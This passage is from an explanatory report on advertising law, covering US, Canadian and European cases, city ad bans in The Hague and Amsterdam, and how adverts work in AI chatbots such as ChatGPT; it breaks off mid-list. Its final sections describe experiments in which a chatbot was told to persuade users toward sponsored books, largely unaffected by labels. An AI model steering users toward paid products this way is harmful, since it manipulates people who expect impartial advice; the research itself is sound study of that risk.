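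Courts can still strike down a ban on advertising in particular places if what it removes does not fit its purpose. Cincinnati tried to tidy its sidewalks by removing 62 racks of commercial leaflets, but it left well over a thousand newspaper racks in place. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 1993 because the leaflet racks were no uglier than the newspaper racks.

Treating a chatbot conversation as a place would run into the same difficulty. A paid recommendation takes up no more of the screen than an unpaid one. People object to it because of what it says and who paid for it, and a court would see that. A rule against adverts that are separate from the answer but cover or interrupt it would be more like a billboard ban.

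### Why labels face an easier test

Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many people would not distinguish from fees. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that clients might owe these costs. A state may make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not too burdensome. The Court thought an advertiser had little to lose from stating a fact. Unlike a ban, a disclosure requirement also gives customers more information.

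The easier test has limits. In 2009 Congress required warnings on the top half of the front and back of cigarette packets, and told the Food and Drug Administration to include pictures of the harms of smoking. Tobacco companies accepted the new written warnings but sued over the nine images the agency chose, and an appeals court ruled for them in 2012. It held that the images were meant to provoke emotion, not just to state facts, and that the agency lacked evidence that they would reduce smoking. Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about a revised set of images in 2024.

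A label reading "This chatbot is trying to manipulate you" would be much harder to defend than one reading "The bakery paid for this recommendation," which states a fact that nobody could dispute.

### Should adverts count as free speech?

The Court's main argument concerns the listener's interests. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the Court in *Virginia Pharmacy* that a shopper may care more about the price of medicine than about the most urgent political debate of the day. People who are poor, ill or old lose the most when they cannot compare prices. He called it paternalistic to withhold facts from adults in case they use them badly.

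Blackmun also argued in *Central Hudson* that if a state thinks people use too much air conditioning, it should restrict air conditioning itself, which voters will notice and can oppose. Controlling what people hear lets officials change behaviour without facing that opposition. This is a good reason to distrust hidden policies, but it may favour the policy that takes away more freedom, since most smokers, for example, would rather lose cigarette adverts than cigarettes.

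Selling is also hard to separate from other speech. The pharmacist could turn his price list into commentary by adding his rivals' prices and complaining about them. An advert for artificial fur may make a point about endangered animals. Stevens noted that even Shakespeare may have written for money, so a profit motive can't make speech less valuable.

Rehnquist replied that free speech matters because citizens need it to govern themselves, and that choosing a shampoo is not part of governing. Elected legislatures regulate prices, wages and safety, and he saw no reason to treat sales messages differently. He compared the Court's approach to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the best-known case from an era when judges struck down economic laws because they disagreed with them. Justice Stephen Breyer made the same comparison in his dissent in *Sorrell*. On this view, barring a drug company from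 using prescription records restricts how it sells drugs without limiting any citizen's part in public debate.

Rehnquist also thought the Court was inconsistent, because it trusts open debate to expose false ideas in politics but lets governments ban misleading adverts. He asked why shoppers need that protection if they can judge for themselves. Justice Potter Stewart had offered an answer in 1976, arguing that sellers know their own products and can check a claim before making it, so a rule against false claims is unlikely to stop them from making true ones.

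Stewart's answer works for prices and ingredients, but less well for Crisp's after-shave advert, which makes no checkable claim. If adverts deserve protection because they inform people, a picture of a surfer deserves less than a price list. But the Court has not made this distinction, and in *Zauderer* it gave pictures in adverts the same protection as words, partly because it did not want officials deciding which pictures were useful. The argument that adults can judge for themselves is also weaker when they don't know they are listening to a seller, which is why hidden sponsorship is the easiest kind of promotion to ban.

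### Testing a ban on paid promotion by chatbots

Suppose a state bans companies from accepting money to have a chatbot promote products to adults. A bakery has been paying a chatbot company to mention its sourdough when people nearby ask about bread. The bakery and the chatbot company sue over the ban.

They might first argue that the *Central Hudson* test is too weak, because the promotion is part of a useful answer that deserves full protection. The Court rejected a similar argument in its 1989 decision on housewares sales parties in university dorm rooms. The seller also gave advice on running a home, but it could have sold the goods without the advice. A chatbot can likewise explain how to choose sourdough without taking a bakery's money, so the *Central Hudson* test would probably apply.

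The bread is legal, and the recommendation is not misleading if it is true and clearly labeled, so a court would next consider the state's reasons. After *Sorrell*, the state should argue that people rely on chatbots for impartial advice and that payment corrupts this advice, not that chatbots are too persuasive. A court would probably accept the argument about corrupted advice as a substantial reason.

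At the third step, the state would need evidence that payment changes what chatbots recommend and that users are worse off as a result. The companies could point out that the law leaves a chatbot's owner free to promote its own products. This would weaken the state's case but not defeat it, because the Court has said a government need not solve every part of a problem at once.

The ban would most likely fail at the fourth step. The companies could propose milder rules, such as requiring labels, keeping adverts separate from answers, or banning paid promotion only in conversations about health or money. To win, the state would have to show that these would not work. The best evidence would be experiments in which people overlooked the labels, or read them and were misled anyway.

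A ban limited to minors would be easier to justify, because courts accept that children are less able to judge a sales pitch. A chatbot company can also withhold adverts from some users and not others, which a billboard's owner cannot do. If the law applied only to users whom the company already knew to be under 18, it would avoid the fault that got the Massachusetts rule struck down. If it required everyone to prove their age, adults could object to the burden. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, but children have no right to see that material, whereas they can lawfully buy many advertised products, such as bread. A ban on showing minors adverts for alcohol would be easier to defend than a ban on showing them any adverts, because minors can't legally buy alcohol.

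A court might uphold a ban limited to undisclosed promotion at the first step of the analysis. If users reasonably take a recommendation for unpaid advice, hiding the payment misleads them, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading adverts. If a court decided hidden payment only sometimes misleads, a label would be the obvious remedy, and states can require one under *Zauderer*.

| | All paid promotion to adults | Paid promotion to minors | Undisclosed promotion |
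|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Legal and not misleading?** | Yes, if labelled | Yes for bread, no for alcohol | Probably not, so the state may ban it |
| **2. Substantial reason?** | Probably | Yes | Yes, preventing deception |
| **3. Directly serves it?** | Needs strong evidence | Needs evidence about children | Yes |
| **4. No broader than needed?** | Probably not | Depends on how it affects adults | Yes |
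| **Likely result** | Struck down | Uncertain | Upheld |

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The example assumes that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output. As of late 2026, American courts have not settled this. In the main case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots he had been using. The company argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined to decide whether the output was protected, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

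Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge declined to recognize those rights only at that early stage, though the headline makes the ruling sound like a broader defeat for chatbot speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, the right that the customers had asserted in *Virginia Pharmacy*. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It contrasts the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which the court applied ordinary defamation rules to false statements by ChatGPT as though a publisher had made them.

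In a civil case about an AI chatbot, the mother's lawyers argued that words are speech only if a person means to communicate something by them. They cited an old case in which judges refused to consider whether a city had violated the free-speech rights of a talking cat named Blackie, a comparison described in National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. However, a chatbot's users have their own interest in what it tells them, and the cat's owners were not asking the court to protect an audience.

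Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends protection on that ground and also because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's goals and limits. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a strong argument for protecting what chatbots say about politics, but a much weaker one for protecting a paid recommendation for bread. Lyons (2026) concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are speech, and adds in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that governments could still regulate some of them. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, also rejected both extremes at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026).

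More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was challenging Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, call that law far too broad.

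An August 2026 ruling from San Jose could matter more for adverts, although it did not concern chatbots' answers. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the decision, reports that a federal court denied motions by several large technology companies and held that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. If higher courts agreed, states would have more freedom to regulate what chatbots recommend. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described choosing and arranging other people's posts as expression, though it did not decide whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

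Even if courts ruled that chatbots' answers are not speech, many of the adverts chatbots carry would still be protected. An advert written by a bakery and shown separately from the answer would have the same protection as one in a newspaper, because a person chose the words. Promotion within the answer would be easier to ban, because the bakery pays for a favourable mention but the chatbot chooses the words. The bakery could reply that it has hired the chatbot to deliver its message, as it might hire an actor.

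## How do courts in Europe and Canada weigh speech against public aims?

Canadian and European courts, like American ones, treat adverts as expression, but they accept more readily that a government may restrict honest adverts for a legal product to reduce demand for it. An advertiser who could defeat a ban in an American court might therefore lose in a Canadian or European one. Courts there usually ask whether the restriction is proportionate, and the answer often depends on how much evidence they demand. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a broad tobacco advertising ban in 1995 because the government had not shown that a milder one would fail. In 2025 a Dutch judge let The Hague keep a ban on adverts for flights and petrol cars without asking for measurements of its effect.

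### Proportionality step by step

Suppose a town bans posters for cakes and sweets within 200 metres of a primary school, and a bakery that rents a poster site opposite the school gates sues. Once the bakery has shown that the ban limits its freedom of expression, the town has to justify the limit in four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Protecting children's health would count. Protecting the town's oldest sweet shop from competition would not.
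2. **Suitability.** The town needs some reason to think that removing the posters will lead children to eat fewer cakes.
3. **Necessity.** No milder rule would work about as well. If banning cartoon characters on the posters would achieve the same result, the town should have done that.
4. **Balance.** The benefit has to be worth the loss. If the ban would spare each child one biscuit a year but close the bakery, it could fail here even though nothing milder would work.

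The American *Central Hudson* test has no separate fourth step of this kind, but the two tests differ more in how judges apply them than in their wording. American judges distrust any attempt to change what adults buy by controlling what they hear. Canadian and European judges usually treat this as an ordinary aim of health policy and often let the legislature choose among reasonable ways of pursuing it.

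### How evidence changed the result in Canada

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of expression, but Section 1 allows limits that a government can "demonstrably" justify in a free and democratic society. The Supreme Court set out its version of the proportionality test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), a drug case, and soon applied it to advertising.

In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, which Dhar and Baylis later linked to lower fast-food purchases. The Court agreed that the ban limited expression but upheld it by three votes to two. Quebec relied partly on a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which found that young children cannot recognise that an advert is trying to persuade them. The evidence was strongest for children under about six and more divided for older ones.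 The majority thought Quebec could still reasonably draw the line at 13, because a legislature protecting a vulnerable group does not have to wait for scientists to agree on exactly who is vulnerable. Toy companies also remained free to advertise to parents. The dissenters thought Quebec had not proved that adverts harmed children.

The federal government lost a harder case six years later, *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995). Its 1988 tobacco law banned nearly all cigarette advertising and required health warnings on packets, but left cigarettes legal to sell. The Court struck down the main provisions by five votes to four. Most of the judges accepted that adverts probably increase smoking, although the scientific evidence was inconclusive. The ban failed at the necessity step because the government had not shown why it needed to ban adverts that gave only plain information about brands, in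 addition to those that linked smoking with glamour or appealed to children.

The government had studied alternatives to a total ban but refused to show the court the results. Justice Beverley McLachlin inferred that the studies probably undermined its case. She left open the possibility of a total ban if the government could show that nothing less would achieve its aim. Later evidence that partial bans do little, such as Saffer and Chaloupka's, might have helped the government show this.

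Parliament passed a narrower law in 1997. It banned sponsorship, "lifestyle" adverts and adverts that might appeal to young people. Companies could still give adults information about their brands in a few places, such as mail addressed to a named adult and publications with at least 85 per cent adult readers. The Court upheld this law unanimously in *Canada v. JTI-Macdonald* (2007).

| | Quebec's children's law | 1988 tobacco law | 1997 tobacco law |
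|---|---|---|---|
| **Adverts still allowed** | Those aimed at adults | Almost none | Brand information for adults, in a few places |
| **Main evidence** | Young children don't recognise persuasion | Little to show that a milder ban would fail | How companies recruit young smokers and reassure worried ones |
| **Result** | Upheld, 3–2 | Struck down, 5–4 | Upheld, 9–0 |

By 2007 the government had much better evidence of how tobacco marketing worked. The Court also pointed to greater knowledge of how addictive and deadly smoking is, and to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which Canada had joined. But the law had also changed, so the ruling doesn't show whether the better evidence would have saved the 1988 ban.

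A total ban on paid advertising would face the same problem as Canada's tobacco advertising ban did in court in 1995, but on a much larger scale, because evidence about cigarettes could not justify banning adverts for products such as bread and bicycles.

### Commercial and political adverts at the human rights court

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 countries that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects expression but permits limits that are "necessary in a democratic society". The Court asks whether a limit meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. It gives national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, because it assumes they know local conditions better.

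States have a wide margin for restricting commercial speech. *Markt Intern v. Germany* (1989) concerned a trade bulletin for small shopkeepers, which reported that a mail-order cosmetics club had failed to refund a customer and asked readers whether they had had similar trouble. German courts ordered the bulletin not to repeat the statements because they found it was competing unfairly on the shopkeepers' behalf. The Strasbourg judges split nine to nine, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Germany. The majority said that even true statements may sometimes be restricted, for example when they give a false impression. The wide margin applied even though the bulletin was reporting a customer's complaint and was not a paid advert.

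Political speech normally gets much stronger protection, even when someone pays to broadcast it. In 2001 the Court ruled against Switzerland for keeping an animal-protection group's commercial off television. The commercial responded to the meat industry's adverts by urging viewers to eat less meat. In 2008 the Court ruled against Norway for fining a station that had shown adverts for a small pensioners' party.

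The Court took a different view in *Animal Defenders v. United Kingdom* (2013). Britain bans paid political adverts on television and radio, and gives the main parties free broadcasts instead. A campaign group wanted to run a commercial that showed a chained girl in a cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The company that cleared television adverts refused it because the group's aims were mainly political, although the commercial itself was not objectionable.

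Britain argued that without the ban, wealthy groups could buy disproportionate influence over public debate. It had considered allowing adverts by campaign groups while capping their spending, but thought rich donors would get round the cap by setting up many small groups. The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the question, and to the fact that the group could still use newspapers, posters and websites. The dissenters could not see why a ban that breached the Convention in Switzerland and Norway was acceptable in Britain just because Parliament had debated it thoroughly.

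The majority also thought that broadcasting still had more immediate power than the internet. That was debatable in 2013 and is much harder to defend now. A court that no longer believed it might see the broadcasting ban as arbitrary, or might see equally good reason for Britain to extend the ban to social media and chatbots.

### The EU's powers and the freedom to conduct a business

The European Union's own courts, in Luxembourg, can strike down an EU-wide advertising ban without considering free speech. In 1998 the EU adopted a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged it, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the whole directive because the EU had no power to pass it.

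The EU's treaties did not let it harmonise national health laws, so it had presented the directive as a way to help trade between member states. The Court accepted this argument for magazine adverts, because magazines that carry cigarette adverts cannot move freely into countries that ban them. It rejected the argument for adverts on café parasols and ashtrays, because banning those does not help trade in the products themselves. A replacement directive in 2003 covered the press, radio, online services and sponsorship with cross-border effects, and left adverts on posters and in cinemas to member states. Germany challenged this directive too, but the Court upheld it in 2006.

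Businesses can also rely on Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". It protects a company's freedom to trade, make contracts and compete. Its wording is weaker than that of most other Charter rights, and the Court of Justice lets governments restrict this freedom in many ways if the restrictions are proportionate and leave the core of the right intact.

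In 2012, for example, a German wine cooperative wanted to describe a low-acid wine as easily digestible. EU law bans health claims for strong drinks and wine, and the Court upheld the ban even assuming the claim was true, because the label did not mention the risks of alcohol. The cooperative could still make, sell and advertise its wine without the claim. The same reasoning would support a ban on one kind of advert more easily than a total ban, because a total ban would make it much harder for a new business to find customers.

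### What The Hague banned

The Hague's council voted on 12 September 2024 to ban what it called fossil advertising. The ordinance (Gemeente Den Haag, 2024) took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers adverts for fossil fuels, flights, flying holidays, cruises, contracts for gas or fossil-fuel electricity, and cars with petrol, diesel or hybrid engines.

The ban applies to any such advert that people can see from a place open to the public, including adverts on private property. Like São Paulo's law, it covers unpaid adverts, so a resident who put an airline's poster in his window for free would break it. Businesses may display their names, logos and adverts on or beside the premises where they carry out the advertised activity, so a travel agency can still advertise flights on its own shopfront. Signposts on business parks are also exempt.

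Other Dutch cities had tried to keep such adverts out through their contracts with billboard companies because they doubted that they could legally do it by ordinance, according to CMS's *Hague court rules municipalities can ban fossil fuel advertising*. Unlike an ordinance, a contract binds only the company that signs it. The council accidentally left the penalty out of The Hague's first text, according to Gemeente Den Haag's *Voorstel van het college inzake Verordening tot wijziging APV fossiele reclame* (2024), which proposes an amendment to add it. The city then held off issuing fines until 1 May 2025, according to Euronews' *Landmark ruling should encourage more cities to ban fossil fuel ads*.

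### The judgment of 25 April 2025

ANVR, the Dutch association of travel companies, and the tour operator TUI asked the District Court of The Hague to suspend the ban. The travel agencies D-reizen and Prijsvrij joined them. They chose summary proceedings, in which a judge gives a quick provisional ruling. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that a judge can suspend an ordinance in such proceedings only if it clearly conflicts with higher law or basic principles of good government. The judge rejected all the companies' arguments.

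The ban's challengers first disputed that the city had any power to act on climate change. *Hague court upholds a municipal ban on fossil fuel ads* (2025), a summary for consumer lawyers, reports that the judge thought the city could make rules within its borders to protect the climate and its residents' health, even if its contribution was small on a national or global scale. The ruling put this informally: "Every little bit helps, and the municipality wants to do its bit."

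The companies could not rely on Article 7 of the Dutch Constitution, which protects expression but explicitly excludes commercial advertising. Article 10 of the European Convention does cover adverts, so the judge had to consider whether the ban was justified. The judge found that the city had given sufficient reasons for thinking it would help protect health and the environment. The companies could still advertise flights in other media, and other kinds of travel, such as train holidays, in the street.

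The companies also argued that the ban broke the EU's rules on free movement, which forbid unjustified barriers to imports, because it would make it harder for foreign firms to enter the Dutch market. The judge answered that the ban treated Dutch and foreign firms alike, that the companies had not shown otherwise, and that health and environmental protection would justify any barrier the ban created. But a rule that treats all firms alike can still affect newcomers more. In 2001 the Court of Justice considered Sweden's near-total ban on advertising alcohol to consumers, and accepted that it hurt imported drinks more than Swedish ones because shoppers already knew the local brands. The companies in The Hague might have done better with evidence of a similar effect, although they had many more places left to advertise than the drinks companies did.

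The consumer-law argument matters most for other advertising bans. An EU directive on unfair commercial practices limits how far member states may go in protecting consumers' economic interests, and the companies argued that the ban exceeded that limit. The judge held that the directive does not affect rules made to protect health or the environment, which were the city's only stated aims. *Hague court upholds a municipal ban on fossil fuel ads* warns that the directive will apply if a city names consumer protection even as a secondary aim, and that a comprehensive ban would conflict with it.

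Galbraith and Crisp objected to advertising because it creates wants or bypasses people's judgement, but a European country that banned adverts for those reasons might breach the directive. A ban on chatbots' paid recommendations might also breach it if the aim was to stop shoppers being misled. The directive forbids some practices outright, including paid promotion disguised as journalism, but national governments cannot add to its list unless the EU changes the law. Otherwise, they would need a different reason for the ban.

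The judge spent little time on the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter protects. He thought the Charter did not apply because the city was not carrying out EU law, and that Article 16 would add nothing to the free-movement argument even if it did. According to Euronews, the ruling weighed residents' health against only advertisers' commercial interests, and called it no surprise that the advertisers lost. That description leaves out travellers, who may want to know which airline has cut its fares.

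### How strong was the evidence?

According to *Hague court upholds a municipal ban on fossil fuel ads*, the judge found it untenable to deny that less flying would directly improve the city's air. This is reasonable, but it leaves open the more doubtful question of whether fewer adverts would reduce flying. Shapiro and colleagues found that sales of packaged goods had an advertising elasticity of roughly 0.02. If flights responded about as much, and the ban removed a tenth of the flight adverts that residents see, residents would book about 0.2 per cent fewer flights. Flights may respond more than packaged goods do, but nobody presented the court with a measurement.

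The judge found the ban proportionate partly because travel companies could still advertise on television and in newspapers. But partial tobacco bans seem to have achieved little because tobacco companies could still advertise elsewhere. Leaving more media open therefore makes a city's ban easier to justify at the balancing step but harder to justify as suitable, meaning capable of achieving its aim.

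In December 2025 the Dutch climate minister, Sophie Hermans, told parliament that the ruling gave no reason to introduce a national ban soon. Her letter, Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2025), says that the judgment was provisional and found only that the ordinance was "not unmistakably" invalid. A national ban would need solid evidence that people would buy less of the products, and a clear threshold for what counts as fossil. It would also have to comply with EU rules on services, which the judge had not considered. Hermans added that adverts affect emissions only if people change their behaviour, and that the council had not linked the ban to measures that would make greener choices cheaper or easier.

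Hermans's caution was partly political, since academics at two Amsterdam universities had already concluded that a national ban was legally possible under certain conditions. ACIL (2025), an international law centre at one of the universities, quotes her summary of that conclusion from a year earlier. But she was right that a national ban would be harder to defend, because shutting a company's advertisements out of every Dutch medium restricts it much more than keeping them off The Hague's streets.

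### Voters and the ban

The Climate Litigation Database's *ANVR, TUI, D-reizen, and Prijsvrij v. The Hague* lists the case as decided and records no appeal. The companies soon had less reason to appeal, because in July 2026 the parties forming the city's new coalition agreed to scrap the ban, according to Drimble's *Haags reclameverbod voor vliegvakanties van tafel* (2026). The travel industry cheered, while the Party for the Animals, which had proposed the ban, called the decision sad (Drimble's *Reisbranche juicht, PvdD noemt het `treurig`* (2026)).

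Although the city that won the case has since lost its enthusiasm, the judgment is still being cited. In a 2026 memo, Gemeente Deventer, the government of a city in the eastern Netherlands, cites it as support for its power to pass its own proposed ban. By November, 12 Dutch municipalities had banned flight adverts and the Party for the Animals was calling for a national ban, according to NPO Radio 1's *Nationaal verbod op vliegreclames, goede maatregel of symboolpolitiek?* (2026).

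### Amsterdam and the steering of lawful choices

Amsterdam had kept fossil adverts out of some spaces since 2021, and on 1 May 2026 it became the first capital to ban street adverts for both high-carbon products and meat. DW's *Why is Amsterdam banning ads for meat?* (2026) reports that the ban covers 1,350 bus-shelter panels, 225 screens in metro stations and 470 freestanding panels, all on city-controlled infrastructure. Shopkeepers can still do limited advertising outside their own premises, and the ban doesn't cover online adverts.

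The billboard company JCDecaux lobbied against Amsterdam's ban and warned the city of "far-reaching financial and legal consequences". DW mentions no lawsuit against Amsterdam, only the failed one against The Hague. A challenger would have to overcome the provisional ruling, and Amsterdam could add that it is deciding what to display on its own bus shelters, where advertisers have no general right to rent space. The Hague could not use this argument for posters on private walls.

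City officials estimated that meat accounted for only 0.1 per cent of spending on outdoor advertising in Amsterdam and fossil-related industries for about 4 per cent, according to *The death of the billboard* (Birchall, 2026). Critics call the city's ban on these ads symbolic. If they are right, it does little for the climate but also costs advertisers very little, so the criticism doesn't settle whether the ban is proportionate.

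A more serious objection is that burgers and flights are legal, and a city should not use its control of the streets to steer people away from them. Some conservative Dutch politicians have criticised the ban for restricting freedom. Jan Willem Bolderdijk, a professor of marketing at the University of Amsterdam who sees value in such bans, does not expect them to change behaviour overnight. He told DW that over decades adverts have helped make flying and cruises seem normal, and supporters hope that removing them will gradually reverse this. If that is the aim, the city does intend to change what its residents want, as the objectors fear.

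Supporters can answer that the adverts were trying to do the same thing, and that residents never chose to see them. Anyone who wants a burger can still buy one. A Dutch city also cannot easily use the more open methods that Justice Blackmun preferred, because it cannot tax flights nationally or limit how many flights people take. His worry that officials would avoid voters' attention also fits The Hague poorly, since politicians debated the ban openly and a new coalition decided to drop it. Still, the election was about much more than the adverts. The coalition's main promises included 4,000 new homes a year and more parking, according to NL Times' *New Hague coalition promises 4,000 new homes per year, less traffic* (2026).

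The objection is stronger when a city restricts only one side of an argument. Amsterdam lets an animal charity use bus shelters to urge people to eat less meat, but bars butchers from advertising meat there. British television does the reverse, allowing butchers to advertise sausages but barring groups with mainly political aims from buying commercials against them. An American court would be suspicious of Amsterdam's rule because it singles out one message. European courts are more likely to ask what the city hopes to achieve and how freely butchers can still advertise elsewhere.

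## How does advertising work inside AI chatbots, and how strongly does it persuade?

Amsterdam's ban covers the city's own bus shelters and screens but not AI chatbots, which became a large advertising business during 2026. The biggest companies have so far sold adverts that appear apart from the chatbot's answer, and none has said that it sells promotion within the answer. Experiments suggest that promotion within the answer is much more persuasive. Placing sponsored books first in a chat hardly changed which books people chose, but when the chatbot argued for them, 61 per cent of people picked one. Labelling the books as sponsored made little difference.

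### How ChatGPT places an advert

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to show adverts in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers, and never let them influence what ChatGPT says (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The first adverts appeared in the United States on 9 February. Someone researching recipes might see one for a meal kit or grocery delivery service, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

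ChatGPT shows adverts only to adults on its free plan or on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. According to OpenAI's user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company excludes accounts it believes belong to under-18s. It estimates age partly from the topics a person discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. Free users can switch adverts off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a large-scale analysis published by the think tank Brookings, examines who sees adverts on the free and low-cost plans.

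To advertise in ChatGPT, a company supplies a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. It can also describe the conversations in which its product might be useful. It sets the most it will pay for a click or for a thousand views, and OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, recommends starting with a bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI chooses between adverts with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction".

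As on Instagram, a lower bid can win if the advert is a better match. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to feed eight people at a picnic. A bakery bids $3 a click with a relevance score of 0.8, and an airline bids $5 with a score of 0.2. In a simple auction that multiplies bid by relevance, the bakery scores 2.4 (3 × 0.8) and beats the airline, which scores 1 (5 × 0.2). The bakery pays only the bid it needed to match the airline's score, which is $1.25 a click (1 ÷ 0.8).

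*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a language model to judge what a user wants over several turns of conversation. This system is separate from the model that writes the answer, which has no access to the adverts unless the user shares one with it. If users allow personalised adverts, the system can also draw on their past chats and on the adverts they have clicked or hidden. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an advert, but not what anyone said to ChatGPT.

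Adverts in ChatGPT are often only loosely matched to the user's prompt. SE Ranking, which sells advert-tracking tools, put 50,006 shopping-related prompts to ChatGPT in the United States in July and got adverts on 26 per cent of them. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, about one in seven of the adverts was no more closely related to its own prompt than to a random one.

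ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Adverts reached 31 European countries in late August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*), and by the end of that month they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, 2026, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*). In October, OpenAI reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and that it was extending it to 89 countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). But $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so OpenAI has a strong reason to look for adverts that earn more.

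In October, OpenAI announced a visual advertising format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) and began testing it in the United States. While ChatGPT generates a picture, the user sees several images from one advertiser, which disappear when the picture is ready. OpenAI labels the advert and keeps it separate from the user's picture. But unlike an advert below an answer, it appears while the user is still waiting for what they asked for, much like a commercial break on television.

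### Adverts near sensitive conversations

When the adverts began, OpenAI said it would not place them near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. In April it stopped automatically blocking adverts in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew that the company was not widely including adverts in such conversations (*ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*). She said it might consider some suitable, such as general questions about exercise or diet.

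OpenAI's current *Ad policies* (2026) depend more on the user's situation than on the topic. OpenAI might show an advert to a man who asks which running shoes suit a beginner, but should not if he says he is recovering from a heart attack. The rules also exclude conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious money problems or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI bans all political adverts. In the United States, it accepts some individually approved health and financial advertisers, such as dentists and mortgage lenders. Since August it has also accepted licensed American lawyers.

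This distinction is more sensible than a ban on every mention of health, but it relies on software to recognise when someone is vulnerable, and it is hard for outsiders to check. SE Ranking found adverts on 29 per cent of its healthcare prompts, but those prompts were commercial questions rather than private conversations about illness, so the finding doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

OpenAI revised its advertising policy seven times between March and November 2026. Some changes only clarified the rules, but others allowed more advertisers or allowed adverts in more conversations. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it may refuse adverts that conflict with its own competitive position, so a new chatbot company may be unable to advertise to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI has not changed its promise to keep adverts out of answers, but that promise is also company policy and could be revised.

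### What other companies do

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares what the main companies had said publicly about their services as of May 2026.

| Service | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled adverts below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Adverts below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
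| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Adverts above, below and in some countries inside the summary |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed, but conversations may affect which adverts people see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but sellers cannot pay to appear in them |
| Claude | No adverts, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

The adverts in Google's AI summaries come from the same campaigns and auctions as its ordinary search adverts, so a shop's advert may appear beside a summary without the shop having asked for it. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that most adverts in Google's AI answers are in those two categories. A bakery would be more likely to reach customers in ChatGPT, if they were discussing what to cook.

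Looking for adverts only in the chat itself would miss Meta's approach. A woman who asks Meta AI about baking might see nothing commercial in its reply, then see an advert for a mixer on Instagram because of that conversation.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has gone furthest in refusing adverts. It has promised not to show sponsored links beside conversations or include product placements that the user did not ask for. This removes the incentive to favour a sponsor, but Anthropic still has an incentive to favour its own products.

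### An experiment with sponsored books

To find out how well a chatbot can sell, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one from a large catalogue of Kindle titles. Participants would receive the book they chose. Without telling them, the researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. They then assigned each participant at random to one of five groups:

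- **Search placement.** An ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top of the results.
- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed its recommendations in a row with sponsored books first, but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** The chatbot looked the same, but the researchers instructed it to persuade people to pick sponsored books.
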